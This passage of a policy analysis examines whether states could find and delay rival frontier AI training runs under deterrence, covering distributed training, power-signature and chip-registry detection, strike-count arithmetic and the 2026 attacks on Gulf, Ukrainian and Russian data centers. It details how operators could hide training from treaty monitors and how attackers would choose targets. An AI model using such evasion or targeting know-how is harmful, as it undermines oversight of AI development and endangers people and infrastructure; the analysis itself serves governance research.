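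More nodes also mean more people who might talk. Parshall estimates that each node needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 nodes would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. These people are probably the best source of information about a network of small nodes, for spies as well as regulators.

### A regulator's tools in an attacker's hands

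Rahman rated ways to catch an owner who uses small nodes to evade a treaty. The last column of the table, which is not from Rahman, gives the nearest equivalent of each method available to a hostile state.

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private evaders | Effectiveness against states | A hostile state's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | None |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Intercepting communications |
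| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Stealing the records |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Recruiting informants |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | None |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | None without an agreement |

Traffic monitoring works poorly because the data is encrypted and there isn't much of it. Rahman calculates that a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP can work with less than 40 megabits per second at each node, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. The owner can also vary when the data is sent or route it through intermediaries. A speed cap would hinder training more, but Rahman rejects it because a regulator couldn't audit every broadband customer and slowing everyone's internet would be politically unacceptable.

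Dispersed training wastes some computation, so it needs more chips, which makes a chip registry more effective. The registry would record who has each chip and when it changes hands. A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Several servers could narrow the area further. Rahman warns that current chips don't have this feature and that regulators can't add it unless the chips already have suitable firmware, so millions of chips will lack it for years.

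A location check of this kind might show that a chip is in the wrong country but not which building it is in. The registry could be far more precise, so a state worried about attack has a reason not to share it with a rival, and this affects any inspection deal between them.

The memory limit helps detection indirectly, by forcing the evader to use about five times as many nodes, which gives inspectors and informants more to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommends adding this limit to its proposed treaty because the owner of a node below the old limit could deny that it was part of anything larger. A hostile state can't impose such a limit, but it also doesn't have to prove anything in court.

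The biggest difference between Rahman's regulator and an attacker is legal authority. The regulator can demand documents, audit companies and enter buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of specialized data center components could disclose what they have sold and to whom. An enemy government has to rely on spies, satellites and hacking. Rahman rates speed caps, chip registries and whistleblower rewards as less effective against states than against private evaders, and that analysis assumes a regulator that can inspect suspicious sites. An attacker with no treaty should expect to do even worse.

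The attacker may have it easier in one respect because, unlike Rahman's evader, a company that spreads out its training to get electricity usually isn't trying to hide. It files for permits, signs leases and issues press releases. An attacker could learn a great deal from these before a war, as long as the owner hadn't yet seen a reason for secrecy. This advantage would probably shrink quickly after a first attack.

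### Telling a training site from a serving site

An attacker with a list of AI data centers still has to decide which ones matter. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies and the arrangements for a given site are often secret.

A site's power use can show whether its chips are training a model or serving users. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips serving users lack this rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated power meter readings for a whole facility and tested a method that follows the rhythm as it drifts. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the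 method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Distributed training methods are unlikely to remove the rhythm, because the chips within each site still exchange gradients at every step.

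In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 chip and used five-second recordings to distinguish training from serving and from non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for classifiers that use data that cloud companies already collect, but says accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers.

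All these methods need a sensor at the site or records from someone who has access to it. A treaty could provide either, but a hostile state would have to get them by espionage. Even then, the attacker could tell that a site was training something, but not which model or how dangerous it was. If a site's only role in reinforcement learning were to generate attempts at problems, it would probably look as if it were serving a chatbot rather than training a model.

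When only a small share of sites are real targets, even a low error rate can produce as many wrong targets as right ones. Suppose an attacker has found 200 AI data centers, of which 20 belong to the run. If its intelligence identifies 90% of the run's sites but also flags 10% of the others, it will flag 18 real targets and 18 wrong ones. If all the other sites were serving users and the attacker had a meter as good as the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, it would flag about 19 real targets and two wrong ones. The technology to tell the sites apart therefore seems feasible, but the states most likely to have access to it are those that have already agreed to let each other monitor their sites.

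An attacker that destroys a serving site by mistake has started a conflict without slowing the project it feared. It has also cut off hospitals, banks or other customers that depended on the service. The defender, meanwhile, can be attacked over a project it isn't running and may have no convincing way to prove that. A defender could mix training with serving to confuse attackers, but this would make every serving site a plausible target.

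### Does MAIM depend on seeing more than states can see?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that these errors could undermine MAIM as a whole. A state might see its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing.

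Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centers are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come too suddenly for spies to report it in time. Development is spread over many companies and worksites, which strains the resources of intelligence agencies. And spying can provoke a rival, especially since an agent who watches an AI project can also steal from it.

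The point about decentralization mostly concerns a country with many developers, rather than one training run spread over many sites. But distributed training makes that problem worse, since an attacker may have to watch several sites for each developer. Even without distributed training, the largest data centers could complete 10^26 operations in about four days, so an attacker that needed weeks to confirm its suspicions would be too late. Spreading the work over smaller sites doesn't necessarily make it faster.

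Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race for superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They think MAIM at least encourages states to talk, signal their discomfort and let each other inspect projects rather than guess. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

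They are right that MAIM didn't create the uncertainty. But MAIM relies on a state being able to disable the right project, and that is no easier because other policies face the same uncertainty. Inspections would address the problem if rivals accepted them. Until then, the best answer to Arnold is probably their observation that security at most AI companies is lax. An informant inside the company could reveal where a run is, what it is for and how well it is going, whether it occupied one site or 50. MAIM would then depend less on satellites and more on security at AI companies remaining lax.

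Informants may also be the only way to learn about algorithmic progress. A better training method changes what a data center can produce without changing the building, its cooling or its power use. Arnold cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. More recently, outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its models.

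Barnett cites estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. The 32,000 H100s in the example of a 10^26 FLOP run draw about 45 megawatts before cooling, enough for satellite images to reveal them if they are all in one place. Even at the low estimate, after two years about 3,600 chips drawing 5 megawatts could train an equally capable model in the same time. The owner could then fit the whole run in one building too small for satellites to identify reliably, with no need to distribute it. The larger runs needed to stay ahead of everyone else would remain easier to see.

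## How many sites would have to be destroyed, and how long would the delay last?

An attacker that knows each site's location and activity must still decide how many to destroy. Destroying a few is enough for a short delay, but a long delay requires destroying nearly all of them, because the remaining sites keep operating.

### One run on ten sites

Suppose a training run needs 100 days on ten equal sites, and an attacker destroys three of them on day 50. The owner has a safe, recent checkpoint, and the other seven sites carry on at once without losing efficiency, as fault-tolerant methods like Decoupled DiLoCo should roughly allow. The remaining 50 days of work take about 71 days at 70% of the original speed, so the run finishes about 21 days late.

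If R days of work remain at full speed and the attacker destroys a fraction f of the capacity, then:

delay = R × f ÷ (1 − f)

Turning this around gives the fraction an attacker must destroy to cause a delay of D days:

f = D ÷ (D + R)

For a delay of one year, f is 365 ÷ 415, or about 88%. With ten equal sites, that means nine.

| Sites destroyed on day 50 | Capacity left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
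| 1 | 90% | 6 days |
| 3 | 70% | 21 days |
| 5 | 50% | 50 days |
| 7 | 30% | 117 days |
| 8 | 20% | 200 days |
| 9 | 10% | 450 days |

The ninth site adds 250 days to the delay, more than the first eight combined. An attacker that stops after five sites, for lack of missiles or will, has done half the damage but caused only a ninth of the delay.

The share of sites that an attacker must destroy stays the same however many there are, so the number rises in proportion, from 18 out of 20 to 176 out of 200. Failed strikes also matter more when there are more sites. If each strike has an independent 80% chance of destroying its site, the attacker has an 80% chance of stopping a run on a single site, but only about a 38% chance of destroying at least nine sites out of ten and about a 21% chance of destroying at least 18 out of 20. It could strike the missed sites again, but by then the owner would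 be expecting it.

An attacker that waits to be sure the run is dangerous causes less delay for each site it destroys. Destroying eight of the ten sites at the start of the run would delay it by more than a year. By day 90, only ten days of work remain, so even destroying nine sites would delay it by only 90 days.

### The same run on one site

If the whole run is on one site, f is 1 and the formula no longer applies. The delay is then the time the owner takes to find other chips and redo any lost work.

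A run concentrated at one site is easy to stop, but the length of the delay depends on what else the owner has. An owner with a safe checkpoint and a comparable cluster ready in two weeks loses two weeks, which is less than the owner of the ten-site run loses from three strikes if it has no spare chips. An owner that has to build a new data center may lose years.

### Spare chips, lost checkpoints and uneven sites

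Spare chips shorten the delay for dispersed runs too. If the ten-site run loses a fraction f of its sites, and the owner replaces them all t days later while the run is still going, the delay is f × t. Losing three sites and replacing them two weeks later delays the run by about four days. Losing nine and replacing them after a month delays it by 27 days. Unless the run also loses completed work, the attack can't delay it for longer than the owner takes to replace the sites.

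A big developer would have plenty of spare chips for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. That run needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 5% of a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's at the end of 2025. If an attacker destroyed 90% of that fleet, the remaining 61,500 H100-equivalents would be nearly twice what the run needs, assuming they were suitable for it and the developer dropped all other work. A run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP would need about 490,000 H100s for the same period, or four fifths of the fleet. The same attack halfway through that run would delay it by more than ten months. A developer trying to stay well ahead therefore has much less spare compute than one content to match last year's best model.

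Losing the checkpoints would delay the run more than losing three sites. If the ten-site run had to start again with seven sites, it would finish about 93 days late instead of 21. But in most distributed training every site holds a whole copy of the model, so any surviving site is in effect a checkpoint. Pipelines are more vulnerable, because destroying one site can remove some of the model's layers. In either case, the owner can cheaply keep several copies of even a 12-terabyte checkpoint in different places.

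Real sites also differ in size. Suppose one of the ten has 40% of the capacity and the other nine share the rest equally. Destroying the largest three then causes a delay of 57 days, compared with 21 when all ten are the same size. The attacker still needs to destroy nine sites to cause a full year's delay, though eight would cause most of it. One large site therefore makes the first strike much more effective but does little to reduce the number of sites that must be destroyed for a long delay.

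The formula also assumes that an owner with only one site left would continue the old run for 500 more days, but the owner might do better to abandon it and start again later. Rahman cites yearly growth of 1.37 times in computation per dollar, 3 times in the efficiency of pretraining methods and 3.5 times in spending on frontier runs. If all three continued from the reduced base, the owner could wait about nine months, train from scratch for four and a half months, and finish about three months sooner than by continuing the old run.

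### A model of strikes on a whole country

A national program has more to lose than a single training run, and it has far more resources to recover with. The most developed public estimate of how long an attack could delay such a program comes from a quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute, built to test whether kinetic attacks could do what MAIM requires.

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use them. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The calculation has four steps:

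1. Set the effective compute at which a country could train an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or a superintelligence.
2. Forecast each country's stock of chips without an attack.
3. Estimate how quickly research improves methods, given the compute available for it.
4. Remove the chips an attack would destroy or prevent, run the forecast again and measure how much later the country reaches each milestone.

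The strike model sorts attacks into minimal, medium and maximal ones.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | Destroys 50% to 90% of existing compute once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production only | Destroys the leading chip and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Does both at once | A similar peak, but later attacks remain effective |
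| Maximal | Does both, then destroys 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

The author puts the delays at roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. A government prepared to keep racing would eventually reach superintelligence anyway.

These results concern attacks on compute alone. The model doesn't include the deaths of researchers, economic collapse or a wider war, any of which could lengthen the delay.

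### Why existing chips matter less than future ones

Destroying 90% of a country's compute would make surprisingly little difference, because the stock grows so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and that an attacker destroys 90% of it without affecting the chips still to come. A year later the country has 1.1 times its original stock instead of twice, or 55% of what it would have had. After three years it has 89%, because the number of chips destroyed is fixed while the total keeps growing.

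The illustration can be extended to chip production by assuming that methods become three times as efficient each year, whatever happens to the chips. The table shows how much later the country would then reach a milestone.

| Time between attack and expected milestone | Destroy 90% of existing chips | Stop all new chips | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 weeks | 23 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 8 months | 33 months |
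| 3 months | 5 months | 2 months | 27 months |

An attack on chip production causes the most delay if it comes years before the milestone, because most of the chips the country will need haven't been made yet. Close to the milestone, the country already has nearly all the chips it needs, so destroying data centers causes more delay. Attacking both destroys existing chips and the capacity to replace them. Combining the attacks has a bigger advantage under these simple assumptions than in the strike model, but they show why the effect of a combined attack lasts longer.

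Chip production is the better target when superintelligence is still far off, but that is also when the evidence for it is weakest. By the time a government is frightened enough by an AI system to consider such an attack, much of the opportunity has gone.

### Chip production as an alternative target

Of everything frontier AI depends on, chip production comes closest to being a single target, because dispersed and concentrated runs both depend on chips from the same few plants. According to Epoch AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. By the strike model's estimate, losing the leading chip and packaging plants would prevent more than 90% of new compute for years.

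Replacement would be slow. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and says adding manufacturing capacity takes years. That is the time needed while the existing plants, their staff and their suppliers are all still working.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that a war over Taiwan could delay AI able to transform the economy until 2043 or beyond. It cited TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, who said that an invader couldn't operate the company's plants because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Production could therefore stop without anyone bombing a factory. Liu's point still holds, but a delay that long now looks less likely, because data centers have many more chips than they did in 2023 and AI systems already do some of the research that makes those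 chips more productive.

Attacking chip production would also hurt many countries uninvolved in the feared project, and possibly the attacker. If China attacked the American chip supply, it would cut off much of its own, because it imports chips made with TSMC's help, both legally and through smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausibly 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute.

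### How dispersal changes the count

In the strike model, the delay depends on the share of national compute that the attacker destroys, regardless of whether the chips are in five buildings or 5,000. How the chips are distributed matters in a separate calculation of how many strikes the attacker needs to reach that share.

Suppose 60% of a country's compute is in 12 equal campuses and the other 40% is in 200 equal smaller sites. An attacker can destroy half the compute by hitting ten campuses, but to destroy 90% it has to hit all 12 and 150 of the smaller sites. Now suppose the country moves the compute in its campuses to 240 equal mid-size sites. The attacker then has to hit 200 sites to destroy half the compute and 390 to destroy 90%. Losing a given share of compute causes the same delay under either arrangement, apart from whatever efficiency the country loses by spreading out its largest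 training runs.

The strike model's count is several dozen targets, including chip plants, an estimate its author considers conservative. The author acknowledges that this count assumes developers will keep putting most of their chips into ever larger clusters. It also treats each site as one target, although a large campus may have several buildings and need several strikes. Even without deliberate dispersal, Mazarr's figure of hundreds of AI-related targets might already be closer for an attacker that wants a long delay. Dozens would be about right for an attacker satisfied with destroying half the compute, but in the model that achieves very little.

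The estimates of China's compute are a weaker point, though they affect the number of sites more than the length of the delay. The strike model draws on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts the chips China obtained and separately estimates the total from what its AI companies appear to use. The model assumes that China starts with about 14% of world compute and falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the United States restricts its supply. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had only about 9% at the end of 2025. If so, an attacker might have fewer Chinese sites to hit, but smuggled chips are among the hardest to find.

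### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

In the strike model, a government under attack can give nine tenths of its surviving compute, and of any built later, to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses it all for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

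Suppose the leading developer has 20% of the country's compute and uses 37% of its chips to serve customers, which is the model's starting assumption. That leaves 12.6% of the national total for its research. An attacker then destroys 80% of the country's compute. If the government gives the developer nine tenths of what is left, the developer has 18% of the original total for research, over 40% more than before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy 86% of the country's compute to leave the developer no better off. If the developer had started with 10% of the total, the figure would be 93%.

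The transfer would take time and waste some of the chips. The developer would get machines of different types, in buildings that other companies had designed for other purposes, and hospitals and banks would lose services they relied on. A government could also seize the chips without waiting for an attack. So some of the gain comes from a reserve that already existed but was too politically difficult to use in peacetime, and the attack only gives the government a reason to use it.

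Distributed training makes that reserve much more valuable. An attacker would probably destroy the biggest sites first, leaving the country with smaller ones, perhaps none big enough for a frontier run. A developer that can train at only one site at a time could use just the best of these for each run, while one that can combine twenty of them, even with different chips, could resume a large run. The strike model adds up the surviving compute nationally, which implicitly assumes that the developer can combine sites this way. A country can therefore benefit from the ability to disperse a run even if it doesn't use that ability until after an attack.

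China may have less of this reserve, and not only because it has fewer chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its resources in clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one of its developers can nearly match the Americans. That would use up much of the benefit of centralization before any attack, and would put the chips in a few conspicuous places. A government can avoid the second problem by giving one developer control of many chips without moving them all to the same campus.

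### Would the replacements arrive?

The strike model's most doubtful assumption is that the country sticks to its construction schedule after the attack. Private investors would be reluctant to pay for another billion-dollar building that might be bombed, and insurers might refuse to cover it. The author acknowledges this and treats the results as describing a government determined to pay for whatever the market won't. A government that thought AI was worth a war probably would pay, at least for a while. A company without such a government behind it could lose far more than the model suggests.

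Even with enough money, a country couldn't quickly order extra chips to replace those it had lost, because manufacturers already sell all they can make. But the recovery in the model doesn't depend on extra chips. It comes from the chips that manufacturers were going to deliver anyway, and because those deliveries grow each year, the loss would still fade over time.

Electricity may be the tighter limit for a country that still has chips but has lost its buildings. Using a financial model of data centers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the time needed to get power affects returns more than energy prices or taxes do. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. In an emergency, a government could suspend permit requirements and take electricity from other users, which private developers can't do. Even so, smaller sites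 would probably get electricity sooner, so rebuilding after an attack might push a country toward mid-size sites even if it had not planned to use them.

### Competing estimates

Several simpler calculations are a check on the delay from losing 90% of a country's compute. In all of them, the country's compute keeps growing at its old rate but stays at a tenth of what it would have been. The delay is then roughly the time compute normally takes to grow tenfold.

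Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. Multiplying the three growth rates that Rahman cites gives about 14-fold growth in effective compute a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap means a delay of about ten months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its research compute and its models' abilities grew at nearly the same rate. Those abilities doubled about every seven months, so tenfold growth would take just under two years.

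These estimates are fairly close together, and all are well above the strike model's result for destroying data centers once, because in the model the loss fades as new chips arrive. The estimates are closer to the model's results for attacks that also stop new production.

Whitfill and colleagues disagree with the strike model about something more important. They measure ability by *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks, timed by how long people take over them, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In their theory, better methods come from experiments, and the supply of experiments depends on compute. The growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute:

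growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If an attacker halved the growth of a rival's compute for four years, the rival would make two years' progress in that time. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too.

The strike model instead uses the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, in which AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that the first milestone is an AI that fully automates software engineering. Since much of AI research is software engineering, that AI speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up the research further. Methods can then improve quickly even with fewer chips, so the strike model caps the delay from a late attack at about three years. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly leave out this acceleration.

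The evidence doesn't settle which is right. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute across about four orders of magnitude, although the gains seemed to level off at the top. They don't consider this result decisive. It is better evidence for the link between compute and ability than for the claim that research can't advance without more compute.

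*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) bears directly on that second claim. It catalogs past improvements in training methods and estimates how many a limit on compute would have prevented. Even a limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of them. A country that had lost even 99% of its chips would still have enough for a great deal of research. But the estimate counts all improvements equally, and the most valuable ones may need larger experiments. It also leaves out the failed ideas that researchers had to test.

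The effect of a late attack may therefore depend mostly on which models the rival already has. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, a country could reach dangerous capabilities quickly even with limited compute. It suggests that an agreement to roll back AI might require countries to delete those systems as well as dismantle data centers. Missiles are poorly suited to eliminating a model, because the owner needs only one surviving copy.

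## What did the attacks on data centers in 2026 show?

Armed forces wrecked working data centers in 2026, so there are now some real attacks to compare with the calculations. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17 and reports that more followed. Most of the coverage concerns Russia's war against Ukraine and Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

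Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, so CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) isn't quite right to describe physical attacks on data centers as unique to 2026. But the attacks in 2026 were far more frequent, and many hit commercial cloud companies.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centers in the Gulf in March, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Amazon's account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), the strikes damaged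 the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems then added water damage.

The Revolutionary Guard's list of further targets named 29 technology sites in the region, by CNN's count, including some belonging to Nvidia and the software company Palantir. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to the news agency. Iran had evidently learned the secret location before the building was finished.

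Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again on July 21. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles and said it attacked because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. The United States attacked a data center in Iran. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centers in the region hit by one side or the other.

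In September, Amazon told customers it could not restore data they had kept only in one of its three UAE *availability zones*, or only in Bahrain. Availability zones are groups of data centers within a cloud region that have separate power and networks, so that a customer using several zones can survive the failure of one. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what services spread over multiple zones were designed to withstand.

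Bahrain's zones had protected customers against accidents, which rarely strike several sites at once, but an attacker can choose to hit them all. However, Iran had attacked Bahrain at least twice by then, so the loss of the whole region is poor evidence of what a few drones can do. The UAE sites are better evidence, because none of these accounts includes a second strike there.

Amazon said most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Yet the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were mostly offline after more than six months, according to the Wall Street Journal. Repair time was therefore a poor guide to how long customers had to stop working, and an attacker who measured success by ruined buildings would have overestimated the effect.

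The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a global cloud company can move most work between regions fairly quickly, but not classified military systems that depend on one location. A training run is more like the work that can be moved, provided that its owner has a checkpoint elsewhere and enough suitable chips to continue.

### Yandex and other Russian companies

Russia attacked several Ukrainian data centers in September. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their connections and companies moved data abroad. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site.

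Ukraine responded in October by striking five data centers in 11 days. The dates below come from the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Yandex, which owns the first three, runs Russia's main search engine and other services, including taxis, payments, email and a large cloud business.

| Date | Location | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
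| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Normal service, according to the bank |
| October 18 | Near St. Petersburg | VK, a social media company | Normal service, according to VK |

VK's assurance is doubtful. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike* that connectivity to VK fell to 56% of its normal level and thousands of users complained, although nobody had established that the strike was the cause.

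Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one of its six major data centers and moving the load to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* (2026), but it hadn't prepared to lose three to drone strikes in four days. By the third strike, its cloud service, which had about 64,000 customers, including banks and shops, was in emergency mode. An analyst whom Meduza quotes took this to mean that Yandex had no spare capacity left. *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the attacks also damaged the sites' power systems.

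Yandex soon began restoring its consumer services, but replacing the equipment will take much longer. Deliveries could take up to six months, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years.

Yandex also arranged for three rivals to take on some of its customers. One was VK's cloud business, and a week later Ukraine hit a VK data center, though it served VK's social network rather than its cloud customers. All these substitutes were in Russia, which Ukrainian drones could reach. Russian law requires companies to store data in the country. Ukraine had limited its own losses by putting copies of critical data in allied European countries, where Russia could not have attacked them without attacking another state.

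### Services and training runs fail differently

The Yandex strikes are a poor guide to how an attack on a dispersed training run would play out. Ukraine hit three of the company's six major sites, and millions of people noticed at once. A search engine or payment system has to answer requests as they arrive, so if it loses half its servers and has little spare capacity, some requests fail that day. A training run has no such deadline, and if its owner has designed it to tolerate failures, it continues on the remaining sites and finishes later.

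In the earlier 100-day example, losing half the sites at the midpoint delayed the run by 50 days. That would be a serious setback in a close race, but much less dramatic than the disruption in Russia. The strikes therefore make destroying half of a training run's sites look more effective than it would be.

The attacks also show how quickly an attacker can hit many sites. At the pace of Ukraine's October strikes, hitting 20 sites would take about six weeks. A government that had divided a training run among 20 mid-size sites couldn't rely on their number alone to protect it from a neighbor that had plenty of drones and knew where the sites were. It would have to use those weeks to move its chips, defend the remaining sites or finish the run.

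### Was a frontier run among the losses?

There is no public evidence that any of these attacks interrupted a frontier training run. The accounts of Amazon's losses concern ordinary cloud services and customer data. Iran threatened Stargate UAE but is not reported to have hit it, and the first part of the complex was not due to open until later in the year. As of September, OpenAI had not signed a lease there, according to the Wall Street Journal.

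All three of Yandex's supercomputers were at sites Ukraine struck, two of them at Sasovo. Companies like Yandex use such machines to train AI models. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank had disclosed whether the attacks damaged their supercomputers, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). The Associated Press reports lasting disruption to Yandex's virtual assistant and to AI chatbots, but these services run models that are already trained, so the disruption doesn't establish that any training stopped.

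Whether or not Ukraine destroyed all three machines, they were too small for frontier training. The Insider gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops, or about 5×10^16 operations per second. That kind of rating measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the less precise arithmetic used in AI training. The machines run on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and based on the rating they probably have 3,000 to 4,000 A100s in total. An A100 trains about a third as fast as an H100, so the machines are equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 1,300 H100s. They would take six to eight years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example.

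Russia could power a training run the size of the one in the example but doesn't appear to have the chips for it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (2026) gives the Kaluga site a capacity of 63 megawatts, which is more than the 45 megawatts the chips in the example would draw before cooling.

Sberbank estimates that Russian AI lags behind American and Chinese AI by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at up to three to five years. The longer estimate fits the size of Yandex's machines better. The Council expects the attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race. Russia was already far behind in that race before the attacks, although Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that they set it far behind.

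### Where chips are scarce

The strikes could still do lasting harm to Russian AI, because Western sanctions make even the old chips difficult to replace. Klimarev told Reuters that Russian buyers have to find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, then import the equipment indirectly and at high cost. Nine days before the first Yandex strike, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, called the shortage of modern chips the main reason for Russia's lag. According to The Insider, people in the industry thought it nearly impossible to get many servers before the end of the year, partly because other cloud companies would be bidding for them.

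Amazon can buy chips that Yandex can't, and it has promised to replace the damaged equipment, but it was still repairing buildings in a war zone. Its customers could use computers in other regions while they waited.

Yandex's three sites may therefore have been close to a singular target, at least for its supercomputers. If the attacks destroyed those supercomputers, the company lost its main training machines and had no quick way to buy more. After a similar attack, a big American developer would have far more chips left and could get new ones more easily. China is in between, because it has much more compute than Russia but relies partly on smugglers, who can't easily fill a sudden order.

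Spreading out the chips would have helped Yandex more than it would help a company with a large reserve. But dividing 3,000 or 4,000 old chips among many sites would have made each site very small, and distributed training would have used the already slow machines less efficiently. A developer with so few chips might do better to keep them in a better-defended place.

### The UAE redesigns its campus

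The UAE's reaction matters most for distributed training. The country had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. On September 11, Reuters reported that the government was revising the plan because of the war. Four of Reuters' six sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead.

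The sources also said that officials were considering building some data centers underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The new design they described also included interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase, would go ahead on its existing site with some added protection.

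All the sources were anonymous and the plan wasn't final. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. Its statement doesn't contradict the report, since the first phase could stay on schedule while the government changed the rest. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or completion dates.

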